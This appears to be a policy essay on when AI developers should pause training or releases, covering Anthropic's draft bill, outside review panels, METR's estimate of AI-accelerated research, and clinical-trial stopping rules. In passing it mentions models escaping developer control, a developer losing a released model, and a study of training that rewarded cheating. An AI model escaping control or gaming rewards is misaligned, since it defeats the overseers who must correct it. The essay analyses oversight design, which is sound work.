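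Governments also press developers to be less cautious. Earlier in 2026, the US Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. A government that wants faster progress may keep quiet about a danger or warn too late. Its silence should therefore never excuse a developer from a pause that would otherwise be required. Anthropic heard no objection before it released Fable, and lost the model three days later.

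The rules below are a hypothetical example of how a developer could put this into practice.

| What the developer receives | First response | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Private advice about its model | Delay release for up to 14 days | Fix the problem, or explain in writing why there isn't one |
| Public warning about a type of risk | Check its own models within 14 days | Pause the affected work if the check finds the weakness or is inconclusive |
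| Written request to hold back | Comply for 10 days | Continue only if a cleared expert finds the evidence adequate or a second agency agrees |
| No warning, or pressure to go faster | No change | Any pause it owes for other reasons still applies |

The ten days roughly match the length of the vaccine pause. That would often be too short to fix a model, but it would give officials time to make their case.

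### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic said in its June statement that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent legal process. The company had been circulating a draft bill in Congress that outlined a possible version of this process, and Politico published the draft on 16 October 2026.

Under Anthropic's leaked draft AI safety bill, the government could block a model only over a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. Only a federal court could order the block, after the Commerce Department had requested it and argued the case itself (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). No other agency or official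 could suspend a model.

The court would not have to defer to the department or to independent evaluators, and it would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) reports the main objection, which is that these rules could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. The draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risks.

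Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, who replied that the power to halt a model was substantial and needed protection against abuse. Cimino compared the procedure to how the government handles urgent workplace and chemical dangers, and added that the bill would leave export controls in place. Mowshowitz would have the government take a model down first and argue about it afterwards, with a quick challenge in court.

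American law supports both approaches. As Perez explains, a workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the plant, and the Secretary of Labor has to ask a court for an order. But under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency can issue its own order for up to sixty days if going to court first is impracticable. Letting the regulator act first seems better suited to a model that could cause irreversible harm within days, as long as the developer can challenge the order promptly.

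Neither of the summer's best-known cases would clearly have met the draft's threshold. The Fable technique had uncovered minor flaws, and nobody was hurt in the attack on Hugging Face. If Congress adopted a test this demanding, officials would have to rely more on requests, and developers' promises to respect those requests would matter more. A developer that wants a judge to decide could promise to withhold the disputed model from the day the government files its petition until the court rules.

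## Could an independent panel decide?

A panel of outside experts could know more about AI than a judge and have fewer political motives than a White House official. Its value depends largely on what the developer must do when the panel objects.

### Three degrees of authority

The weakest kind of panel reads the evidence and gives its opinion, but someone else decides. Most data monitoring committees in clinical trials work this way.

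A stronger panel can send the decision to the company's board. If the panel finds a safety argument inadequate, executives have to stop until the board has voted. The board may overrule the panel, but it has to publish its reasons, so its members can't later claim they didn't know about the panel's objections.

The strongest kind of panel makes findings that bind the company, so training stops when the panel objects and restarts when it is satisfied. Directors are likely to resist this because they remain legally responsible for a company they no longer fully control. The board can also usually revoke the panel's power, unless it has signed a contract with someone who could sue.

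Developers have found it easier to give real power to insiders. In 2024 OpenAI gave a committee of its own directors the authority to delay a release.

### How to set up a panel

If the developer's executives choose and pay the panel's members, they can replace a critic when that member's term ends. Long fixed terms and a budget that the developer cannot cut would help. A panel that served several developers would also depend less on any one of them.

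Panel members need to see unpublished test results, and preferably to test the model themselves. They could keep the details secret and publish only their verdict, but the public would then have to trust the panel.

Any deadline for the panel needs a rule for what happens if the panel misses it. If the developer may then go ahead, it gains by answering the panel's questions slowly, but if it has to wait indefinitely, the panel can stop work by doing nothing. One compromise is to let the developer go ahead after 30 days, not counting days when it owes the panel documents.

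The panel also needs a standard of proof and a rule about who must meet it. "Stop if we find the model dangerous" and "stop unless the developer shows that the model is safe" give opposite results when the evidence is poor, as it often is.

Finally, experts disagree. Suppose a panel has five members who judge independently. Each has a 10% chance of seeing danger where there is none and a 70% chance of recognising a real danger. These invented figures illustrate how much the voting rule matters.

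| Votes needed to stop work | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of missing a real danger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.2% |
| 2 of 5 | 8% | 3% |
| 3 of 5 | 1% | 16% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 83% |

Panel members would read the same documents and tend to make the same mistakes, so the voting rule would matter less than if their errors were independent. Still, requiring a simple majority is probably too strict for a short pause. The panel could require two votes to start one and a majority to extend it.

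### External review at Anthropic

Anthropic already gives outside reviewers a formal role. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. External review is required if the report both covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one past the automated R&D threshold, and is so heavily redacted that readers of the public version could not meaningfully judge its conclusions.

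Anthropic's chief executive, Responsible Scaling Officer, board or Long-Term Benefit Trust (which elects most of the company's directors) can each declare that a report is redacted heavily enough to require review if the model is highly capable. But the company itself decides whether a model is highly capable. A model just below that threshold needs no review, however much Anthropic redacts, unless the Trust asks for one.

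The rules on conflicts of interest are fairly strict. A reviewing organisation, its individual reviewers and everyone above them in the organisation may have no financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and those above them also may not be related to, in a romantic relationship with or living with anyone at Anthropic. A reviewer's revenue and reputation should not depend entirely on continued work for Anthropic and similar companies.

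Reviewers receive the full report, apart from anything Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons. They assess its reasoning, say where they disagree, and judge whether the redactions in the public version are justified. They must not disclose confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct.

Anthropic sends the report to the board and the Trust after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have made their decision. It may send the report to reviewers up to a week later, and it asks for their comments within 30 days. The public could therefore first see the criticism more than five weeks after the decision. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report, and that it may later require this.

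Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to demand a public or private review of all or part of a report, and it must approve the reviewers. It also receives regular briefings. Its strongest power is a veto over risk reports that rely heavily on marginal risk, a power the board also has. However, the board only has to consult the Trust before changing the policy, so it could remove these powers even if the Trust objected.

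The external reviewers cannot stop a model or even force the board to vote on one. The timing of the reports also limits them, since Anthropic can release or start using a model between reports and explain itself afterwards.

The reviews so far have been candid. In May, METR (2026) found that the automated R&D section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. A month later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, and nothing in the policy required it to fix the argument first. The release doesn't show that Anthropic ignored a warning, because a weak argument for safety isn't proof of danger.

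### METR's assessment of research speed

METR had much more access to Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026, when it studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. It received free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

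Anthropic gave METR its scores for unreleased models, but could decline individual requests. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR did not ask to try those models itself. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions.

In its main calculation, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare how quickly new models' scores had risen since October 2025 with how quickly they had risen before.

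| Basis of the estimate | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Judgment of most of the team, using all the evidence | About twice, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them |

The confidence interval in the first row is too narrow because it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The lower figure in the third row has at least two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence concerns tasks with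 clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. One employee thought hiring was the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and even a researcher who works 12 times faster has to wait for training runs to finish.

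Access to private documents allowed METR to suggest a correction that no outsider could have made from Anthropic's public statements alone. In its public August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, as Brinsa recounts, the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

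The public saw far less, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public and used it on most of METR's best evidence. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and conceded that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Anthropic's Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

Redactions on this scale harm a panel that can only comment more than one with binding powers, because a panel that can only comment has to persuade people, which is hard to do without showing them the evidence. A panel with binding powers only needs to see the evidence itself, although the public might not accept its authority for long if the evidence stays hidden.

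The panel's decision would also depend heavily on the standard of proof. A doubling in the pace of progress can meet Anthropic's automated R&D threshold. METR's findings would have been enough for a panel that had to stop training once a doubling was plausible, but not for one that needed clear evidence. If the standard were "more likely than not", the members might well have split, as METR's own team was not unanimous about the pace. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought the threshold looked "already" crossed. But the threshold compares current progress with Anthropic's fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much, and METR's baseline may have included an unusually slow period.

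### Evaluators inside the company

METR's assessment took 11 weeks. If Anthropic was advancing at twice its earlier pace, it made as much progress in that time as it once made in about five months. Evaluators already inside the company could answer faster, because they would know the systems and staff before a dispute began.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and a place to work in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic had promised stronger outside assessment in September, and had signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

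The terms for publication seem better than those for the November assessment. According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, Anthropic cannot veto what the embedded team publishes, and can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, including customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. The architecture category could still cover some of what outsiders most want to know.

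Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators placing resident examiners in large banks. METR's staff have similar access but less authority. American bank examiners work for agencies that can order a bank to change its conduct, whereas METR's staff can only publish. Anthropic doesn't pay them, but they depend on its continued goodwill for access. AI companies in general give METR access and free use of their models.

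Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and Accenture, a consulting firm, and has been in early talks with Hugging Face. Accenture partners commercially with Anthropic to sell AI services to businesses. It is so large that it hardly depends on Anthropic, but a strict panel would probably exclude it. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, told reporters that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

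Amodei wants the law to require embedded evaluators. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists them third among his five principles for legislation. If a law also created a panel with power to stop work, the evaluators could gather the facts and the panel could decide. Separating the two jobs would also help because people who share an office with a company's staff for a year may find it hard to vote against them.

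### The panel in the Microsoft-OpenAI contract

OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest backer, have already agreed to let a panel decide a question with a lot of money at stake. Under an earlier deal, OpenAI's board could declare that the company had reached AGI, which would have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's later technology. In October 2025, the two companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any such declaration.

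OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end at that point or in 2030, whichever came first, but its rights to OpenAI's models and products would last until 2032 regardless. OpenAI therefore had reasons to want an early finding and Microsoft a late one, so each had an incentive to stop the other from influencing the panel.

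A safety panel would lack that balance if the only other party were the public, which is not represented in the process and usually cannot sue. The contract also let the panel act only after OpenAI had made a declaration. A safety panel with the same limit would be nearly useless, since a developer could avoid a pause by never declaring its model dangerous.

The companies did not publish the members' names, the method of choosing them or the test they would apply. In April 2026, about six months after agreeing to the panel and without any finding of AGI, the companies renegotiated their deal. OpenAI's payments now run until 2030, up to a fixed total, regardless of its technical progress. Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. These terms appear to leave the panel with nothing to decide.

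They had good commercial reasons to prefer a date. A date is easy to verify, and investors can plan around it, whereas experts could argue for months about whether a system counts as AGI. A pause condition can't rely on a date, because a date doesn't show whether a model is safe. But the panel can answer a narrower question than "Is this AGI?", such as whether outside testers got past a particular safeguard.

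### Recombinant DNA and superintelligence

Scientists have paused research before without giving any panel legal power. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different organisms. The first kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The second would join DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria.

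The pause was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the new molecules from spreading. The letter called for an international meeting but did not name anyone who could declare either condition met.

In practice, the decision was made at the meeting, which brought about 150 people, most of them scientists, to Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work could restart under containment rules that grew stricter with the estimated risk, and that some experiments should still wait. The organisers, including Berg, drafted the statement, and nearly everyone present supported it. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, issued guidelines that its grant recipients had to follow.

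Berg later wrote that scientists had observed the pause universally. It had advantages that a pause in AI training would lack. It covered a few types of experiment in a small field, lasted seven months, and cost the laboratories little money. Researchers who broke it would have had trouble publishing their results. But the arrangement was not very independent, because the people deciding had a stake in the outcome. The letter's signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had helped invent the technique, and many who voted at Asilomar wanted to get back to work. Later experience suggested that the hazards were smaller than they had feared, so the decision to restart turned out well.

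An October 2025 statement on superintelligence, published by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, sets a far more demanding condition. Its signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". They did not specify who would decide whether these conditions had been met.

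That may not matter much in a statement of principle, but it leaves a lot open in a rule for resuming work. A poll of AI researchers would include many who work for the developers, and excluding them would lose much of the expertise. If "broad" meant 90%, a small minority could keep the ban in place indefinitely, while at 60% the work could restart with two in five experts still expecting it to go wrong. The United Nations decided in August 2025 to create a 40-member scientific panel on AI, but its task is to summarise evidence without prescribing policy. Before adopting the statement's condition, a developer would have to choose the experts, the question they would answer and the share who must agree, and do the same for the public.

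## What do clinical trials teach about stopping rules and outside evidence?

Medical researchers have used outside panels to monitor some experiments since the early 1960s, and they have worked out in detail how strong the evidence for stopping should be. In a randomised trial, chance determines which patients get a new treatment and which get a placebo or the usual care. If the treatment is killing people, the researchers should stop giving it, and if it plainly works, they should offer it to everyone. But someone has to look at the results before the trial ends to find that out, and looking early causes other problems.

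### Who sees the results and who decides

A data monitoring committee reviews the interim results. According to the University of Washington's *Interim Monitoring* (2023), a set of course slides, the committee typically has three to nine outside experts, including doctors, a statistician or two and an ethicist, and meets once or twice a year. An independent statistician prepares the comparison between the groups, and the committee discusses it in private. The sponsor, who is responsible for the trial, and the investigators, who run it, stay blind, meaning they do not know which group is doing better.

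The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains in draft guidance, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), that people who know the interim results may run or analyse the trial differently. For example, an investigator who knew that the drug was ahead might stop enrolling patients who seemed likely to do badly, and a sponsor might switch to whichever measure of success looked best. The FDA also advises against committee members who have other financial ties to the sponsor or its direct competitors, or who are known for strong views on the treatment.

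The committee only makes recommendations and the sponsor decides, but sponsors almost always accept the advice, according to the University of Washington slides. One likely reason is that a refusal would be hard to defend. The sponsor agreed to the committee's written charter before anyone saw results, and the FDA can ask for the committee's records after the trial.

### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

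Even if a drug does nothing, chance will make one group in the trial do a little better than the other. Statisticians measure this difference with a z-score, which is the difference divided by its standard error, a measure of how much such differences vary by chance. If researchers analyze the results only once, at the end of the trial, a drug that does nothing has a 5% chance of producing a z-score above 1.96 or below -1.96, the usual threshold for a "statistically significant" result.

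A committee that applies the same 5% significance threshold every time it looks at a trial's data raises its risk of a false positive with each look. The risk of at least one is 8.3% with two evenly spaced looks, 14.2% with five, and 24.8% with twenty. If each of five looks used entirely new patients, the risk would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%. It is lower in a real trial because each look includes all the earlier patients, so the results tend to agree. Still, a committee that kept looking forever would be certain to get a false positive.

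Statisticians solved this by raising the bar at each look so that the total risk stays at about 5%. The best-known methods, which take their names from their inventors, set these z-scores for a trial with five looks:

| Look | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming | Haybittle-Peto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.413 | 4.562 | 3 |
| 2 | 2.413 | 3.226 | 3 |
| 3 | 2.413 | 2.634 | 3 |
| 4 | 2.413 | 2.281 | 3 |
| 5 (final) | 2.413 | 2.040 | 1.96 |

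Pocock's boundary is the same at every look. It makes early stopping fairly easy, but a trial that ends with a z-score of 2.2 fails. The same trial would have succeeded without the earlier looks. Researchers have to enrol more patients to make up for this. Pocock himself advises against the method.

The O'Brien-Fleming boundary at look i is 2.040 × √(5/i). It starts very high, when there are few patients and the staff may still be learning the procedures, and ends close to the ordinary standard.

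Haybittle-Peto is the simplest, requiring a z-score of 3 at every look before the last and 1.96 at the last. The sudden drop can have odd results. In a trial with five looks, a z-score of 2.8 at the fourth is not enough to stop the trial, but 2.0 at the fifth counts as success, even though the evidence has become weaker.

### One result, different decisions

Suppose a trial plans to enrol 1,000 patients, with a look after every 200. At the third look, 60 of the 300 patients on placebo have died, compared with 37 of the 300 on the drug. These numbers are invented. The death rates are 20% and 12.3%, a difference of 0.0767. The rate for both groups together is 97/600, or 0.1617, which gives:

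standard error = √(0.1617 × 0.8383 × (1/300 + 1/300)) = 0.0301

z = 0.0767 / 0.0301 = 2.55

The trial stops under Pocock's rule because its z-score of 2.55 is above the threshold of 2.413. It continues under O'Brien-Fleming, where the threshold is 2.634, and under Haybittle-Peto, where the threshold is well above 2.55. If the death rates stayed the same, the z-score would reach about 2.9 at the fourth look, which would be enough to stop the trial under O'Brien-Fleming but not under Haybittle-Peto.

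The same thing can happen with real data. *Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials* reanalysed a trial of treatments for myeloma, a blood cancer, as if its organisers had used different rules. Two-thirds of the way through, the new treatment's advantage was small. Under an O'Brien-Fleming rule the trial would have gone on, while under a Pocock rule it would have stopped as futile, meaning unlikely to show a benefit. The results being judged were almost the same, with hazard ratios of 0.87 and 0.88. (A hazard ratio compares how fast bad events occur in two groups, and 1 means no difference.)

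All of these rules keep false positives to roughly the same overall rate, so none of them is wrong. But if researchers could choose a rule after seeing the data, they could often pick one that gave the answer they wanted.

### Looks at unplanned times

These boundaries assume a fixed number of evenly spaced looks, but committees don't always meet on schedule. DeMets and Lan (1994), in *Interim Analysis*, describe how this became a problem in a trial of propranolol, a heart drug. The trial used O'Brien-Fleming boundaries with seven planned looks. The z-score passed the boundary at the sixth, and the trial ended almost a year early. Critics pointed out that the meetings had followed the calendar, so the number of new deaths between looks varied. They also wondered what the committee could have done if it had wanted an extra meeting.

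Lan and DeMets' answer was to fix how fast a trial may use up its permitted risk of a false positive, and leave the dates open. Progress is measured by the information fraction, t, such as the share of expected deaths that have occurred. In the most popular version, for a 2.5% risk of wrongly finding a benefit, the total risk used up by t is:

risk used = 2 × [1 − Φ(2.2414/√t)]

Φ(x) is the share of a normal bell curve that lies below x. In the University of Washington's example, researchers expect 200 deaths, and the committee first looks at the data after 58, when t is 0.29. The formula allows a cumulative false-positive risk of only 0.003% by then, so the z-score has to reach 4.00. At 110 deaths, the cumulative allowance is 0.25% and the threshold is 2.81. By the end, the full 2.5% is available and the threshold is 1.97. If worrying news arrived between planned looks, the committee could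 add a look and calculate the threshold for it.

A committee could abuse this by looking more often when the results neared the boundary. DeMets and Lan report that with the usual formulas this makes little difference, even if the committee more than doubles the number of looks. With a badly chosen formula, someone determined to cheat could at worst double the risk of a false positive.

Committees also treat harm differently from benefit, and the FDA says it is usually right to demand less proof to stop a trial for harm. The organisers of CAST, a trial of drugs for irregular heartbeat, stopped it because of unexpected harm when fewer than 10% of the expected events had occurred.

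### CARET and the Finnish smokers

These calculations use only a trial's own data. CARET, an American trial, tested whether beta-carotene and vitamin A prevented lung cancer better than a placebo in 18,314 smokers, former smokers and men who had worked with asbestos. In April 1994 the chair of its monitoring committee learned that ATBC, a Finnish trial of 29,133 male smokers, was about to report 18% more lung cancers among those who took beta-carotene than among those who did not.

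*Stopping the Carotene and Retinol Efficacy Trial*, by committee members Miller, Buring and Williams, describes what happened next. The committee brought forward an analysis planned for the autumn and met in August. One group had more lung cancer than the other, though the difference wasn't large enough to cross the O'Brien-Fleming boundary. The members had until then seen the groups only under code names. They agreed to break the code and found that the group with more cancer was taking the supplements.

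The members then split evenly on whether to stop, and the chair chose not to use his casting vote. Those who wanted to continue argued that the result could still be due to chance, that nobody knew how beta-carotene could speed up cancer, and that stopping would hurt other beta-carotene trials. Those who wanted to stop thought it extremely unlikely that two trials would show the same harm by chance, and they put the participants' safety first.

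The stopping boundary could not settle the argument because it did not account for the Finnish trial, ATBC. It was based only on how surprising CARET's own results would be if the supplements were harmless. Anyone who had seen ATBC's results already had a reason to expect harm and needed less evidence from CARET to believe in it, but the committee had no rule for how much less.

The committee decided to wait for more data and asked whether the trial could still show a benefit if the harm stopped. By September 1995 the excess had kept growing at about the same rate, and a benefit had become extremely unlikely. The committee voted unanimously to recommend stopping the supplements. Three statisticians reviewed the recommendation for the US National Cancer Institute, the trial's funder, and the investigators stopped the supplements in January 1996, 21 months before the planned end.

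By then, participants taking the supplements had had 28% more lung cancers and 17% more deaths. The National Cancer Institute's *Beta Carotene and Vitamin A Halted in Lung Cancer Prevention Trial* (1996) said that this was not statistically significant evidence of harm but closely resembled the Finnish results. The American College of Cardiology's *The Beta Carotene and Retinol Efficacy Trial* (2010) gives a 95% confidence interval of 3% to 33% for the increase in deaths, which would be significant in a trial whose data were analyzed only once. The institute presumably applied the stricter standard for interim results.

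Miller and colleagues defend the delay. They doubt that stopping a year earlier would have prevented many cases, if any, because the harm persisted after people stopped taking the supplements. That is a weak defence of the decision itself, because nobody could have known in August 1994 that the harm would persist. A better defence is that the investigators had promptly told all the participants about ATBC and reminded them that they could stop. Only 606 participants became inactive, according to Oncology NEWS International's *The CARET and the Stick*.

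CARET's results in turn became outside evidence for the Women's Health Study, a trial with 40,000 participants, which dropped beta-carotene partly because of them. Julie Buring, one of CARET's monitors, led that study. Experts with no connection to the outcome are hard to find in a narrow field.

### ADAPT and the painkillers

Ten years after ATBC, the researchers running ADAPT responded to outside evidence within a day. They were testing whether the painkillers celecoxib or naproxen could prevent Alzheimer's disease in people aged 70 or over with a family history of it. On 17 December 2004, the organisers of APC, a trial of celecoxib for preventing colon polyps, announced that they were ending it early. APC patients on the dose that ADAPT used had suffered heart attacks, strokes and similar events at 2.3 times the rate of those on placebo, and patients on double that dose had suffered them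 at 3.4 times the placebo rate.

ADAPT's steering committee, the investigators in charge of the trial, suspended both drugs the same day, though the trial's own data had given them little reason to. *Cardiovascular and Cerebrovascular Events* (ADAPT Research Group, 2006) reports a hazard ratio of 1.10 for celecoxib, with a confidence interval of 0.67 to 1.79. Naproxen looked worse, at 1.63 (1.04 to 2.55), but the investigators had decided which events to combine only after the trial stopped.

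The investigators concede that the naproxen data would not ordinarily have justified suspending the drug. They suspended it because continuing with naproxen alone would have implied that it was safer than celecoxib, which their data did not support.

The cardiologist Steven Nissen criticized the decision to stop the trial in *ADAPT: The Wrong Way to Stop a Clinical Trial* (Nissen, 2006). For the standard combination of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths, the difference between naproxen and placebo was not significant, and an O'Brien-Fleming boundary would have ruled out stopping. He blamed officials at the National Institutes of Health, who he said had looked at the unblinded results and ended the trial without a scheduled safety review. The investigators say their own committee voted to suspend treatment after consulting the funder and the chair of the monitoring committee.

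Government agencies then warned the public about naproxen and frightened many patients. Nissen cites a later review of observational studies that found naproxen did not increase risk (relative risk 0.97). He adds that by stopping early, the organisers deprived the participants of any benefit from their effort and left data that nobody could interpret reliably.

Nissen seems right about naproxen, but his argument is much weaker for celecoxib. A stopping boundary for ADAPT's own data could not help interpret another trial of the same drug at the same dose. The participants were also healthy people who might never have developed Alzheimer's, so they had little to gain from taking the risk. Six days later the FDA halted prevention trials of celecoxib. ADAPT's mistake was to apply evidence about one drug to another, and a rule written in advance could have specified which treatments would stop.

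### The gene-therapy hold of 2003

When children in a French trial developed leukaemia, the main question was again how far to generalise from the evidence. Doctors at the Necker Hospital in Paris had treated ten children with X-SCID, a severe immune deficiency, using a retrovirus to carry a working gene into their cells. In September 2002 they reported that one boy had an illness resembling leukaemia, and the FDA paused three similar American trials. Some experts thought the case might be a fluke, since two of the boy's relatives had developed cancer at a young age. In October the US authorities decided to let the trials continue with closer monitoring.

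None of the halted trials had restarted when the FDA learned of a second case on 20 December, according to Science (2003). In January the agency suspended about 27 more trials that used retroviruses to put genes into blood stem cells, even though those trials were for other diseases. An FDA official said there was no evidence that the patients in them were at risk (Center for Genetics and Society).

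The FDA widened the hold as the evidence grew. After one case it stopped the trials most like the French one, and after the second it stopped those that shared the suspected cause. That seems a sensible way to handle a small number of incidents. Two cases among ten children were too few to estimate the risk precisely, but they made coincidence a much less plausible explanation.

British advisers said they would not halt a similar trial in London (Progress Educational Trust), although *Science* reported that the trial had suspended treatment. The lead French doctor, Alain Fischer, had asked colleagues abroad to keep the second case confidential until he had spoken to the families. Regulators and other researchers therefore heard about the danger before the public.

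The hold delayed a treatment that worked and that many regarded as gene therapy's first clear success. At the end of February, FDA advisers recommended allowing the therapy for X-SCID only when a patient had no other option (Coghill (2003), in *FDA Panel Says Gene Therapy For SCID Should Be Last Resort*). This meant work could restart first for the patients with the most to gain. A third French child later developed leukaemia, and the FDA intervened again in three American trials (California Healthline's *FDA Suspends Gene Therapy Experiments After Cancers Reported*).

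| | CARET | ADAPT | US gene-therapy trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evidence | More lung cancer in a Finnish trial | More heart attacks and strokes with the same drug and dose | Two leukaemia-like illnesses in a French trial |
| The trial's own data | More lung cancer, but short of the boundary | Little sign of harm from celecoxib, a weak sign from naproxen | No known cases |
| Time from the news to the stop | About 21 months | Same day | About a month for the wider hold |
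| Who decided | Investigators, on the monitors' advice | Steering committee | FDA |

### What US guidance says about outside evidence

The FDA's draft says a monitoring committee may consider outside information and recommend, for instance, stopping the trial, dropping one treatment, changing the dose or telling participants about a new risk. The agency still listed the document as a draft in July 2026.

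The FDA makes an exception for changes to a trial's design. Suppose another trial reports that a drug works only in older patients, and the committee proposes restricting its own trial to them. Because the committee has seen the interim results, nobody can be sure that those results did not influence the proposal. The FDA therefore wants the sponsor or steering committee, who have not seen the interim results, to propose such changes.

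If the FDA has critical safety information from another trial of the same product, or of a related product from the same sponsor, it may ask the sponsor to confirm that the committee knows about it. It may also ask to meet the committee. Committees for closely related trials can consider sharing confidential results with each other when an unexpected danger appears.

The guidance, however, leaves committees to decide how much outside evidence is enough. Some researchers give their committees firmer instructions. The *Protocol for a randomised controlled trial of treatment of asymptomatic candidiasis* lists assessing new external evidence among the committee's duties. The protocol for *Ceftolozane-tazobactam versus meropenem for definitive treatment of bloodstream infection* also sets a standard of proof. The board considers other trials alongside its own data and reports if it finds proof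 "beyond reasonable doubt" that a treatment is clearly right or wrong, which is a high standard for showing harm.

### What carries over to AI

The case for fixing rules in advance applies directly to AI. As in the invented trial, a developer that wrote its rule after seeing the result could write it to produce the decision it wanted, because METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace fell so close to the company's threshold.

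The arithmetic of repeated looks also applies to a developer that watches many outside signals. If it follows 20 independent signals, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm per year, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 64%. The developer could limit the total risk, as Lan and DeMets did for trials. To keep the yearly risk of a needless pause at 10% with four independent signals, it could allow each one a risk of about 2.6%. Nobody knows the false-alarm rate of a government warning, so such figures would be rough. A simpler solution is to let most signals start a check and only the strongest start a pause.

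Developers can copy only part of this separation of roles. Engineers need test results to train a model, so they cannot stay blind to them as a drug company does. But the people who grade a model's answers need not know which model they are grading or what score would trigger a pause. An outside group could apply the pause rule to the scores, so that no one whose bonus depends on the outcome has to interpret a borderline result.

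A written place for outside evidence would have helped CARET's committee most, and it would probably help a developer too. The rule could say how much a rival's incident changes the meaning of the developer's own tests. Suppose a test detects 70% of models that can escape their restrictions and wrongly flags 10% of those that can't. If the developer starts out thinking there is a 5% chance that its model can escape, a positive test raises that to 27%:

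(0.05 × 0.7) / (0.05 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.27

Now suppose a rival's similar model has just escaped, so the developer's starting estimate is 30%. The same test result then implies a 75% chance. The numbers are invented, but they show why a developer should accept weaker evidence from its own tests as grounds for pausing once another company has had an accident. ADAPT suggests that the rule should also define "similar".

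### What does not carry over

Much of the precision in clinical trials comes from the control group. CARET's monitors could see that the supplements were doing harm because half the participants took a placebo. If attacks on hospitals increase after a developer releases a model, no one can observe how many would have happened without it. Developers can't run a controlled experiment on a model's effect on society, but they can run them on narrower questions. Anthropic, for example, compared a model before and after training on tasks that rewarded cheating.

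The boundaries also assume many similar patients. A trial might follow thousands of people taking the same pill, so the first 600 are a fair guide to the next 400. A developer releases a few models a year, each more capable than the last, so a safe record with earlier models is much weaker evidence about the next one. The developer also can't calculate an information fraction, because nobody knows how many incidents to expect before AI development is "complete". The reasons for using 2.413 or 4.562 as a threshold in a trial therefore don't carry over to a developer's pause decisions.

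AI developers could also copy the wrong part of trial practice. The O'Brien-Fleming boundary is very hard to cross early in a trial, which is reasonable when the question is whether a drug works and waiting delays the answer by a few months. For a model that might cause irreversible harm, early evidence is the most useful, so CAST's early stop for harm is the better precedent.

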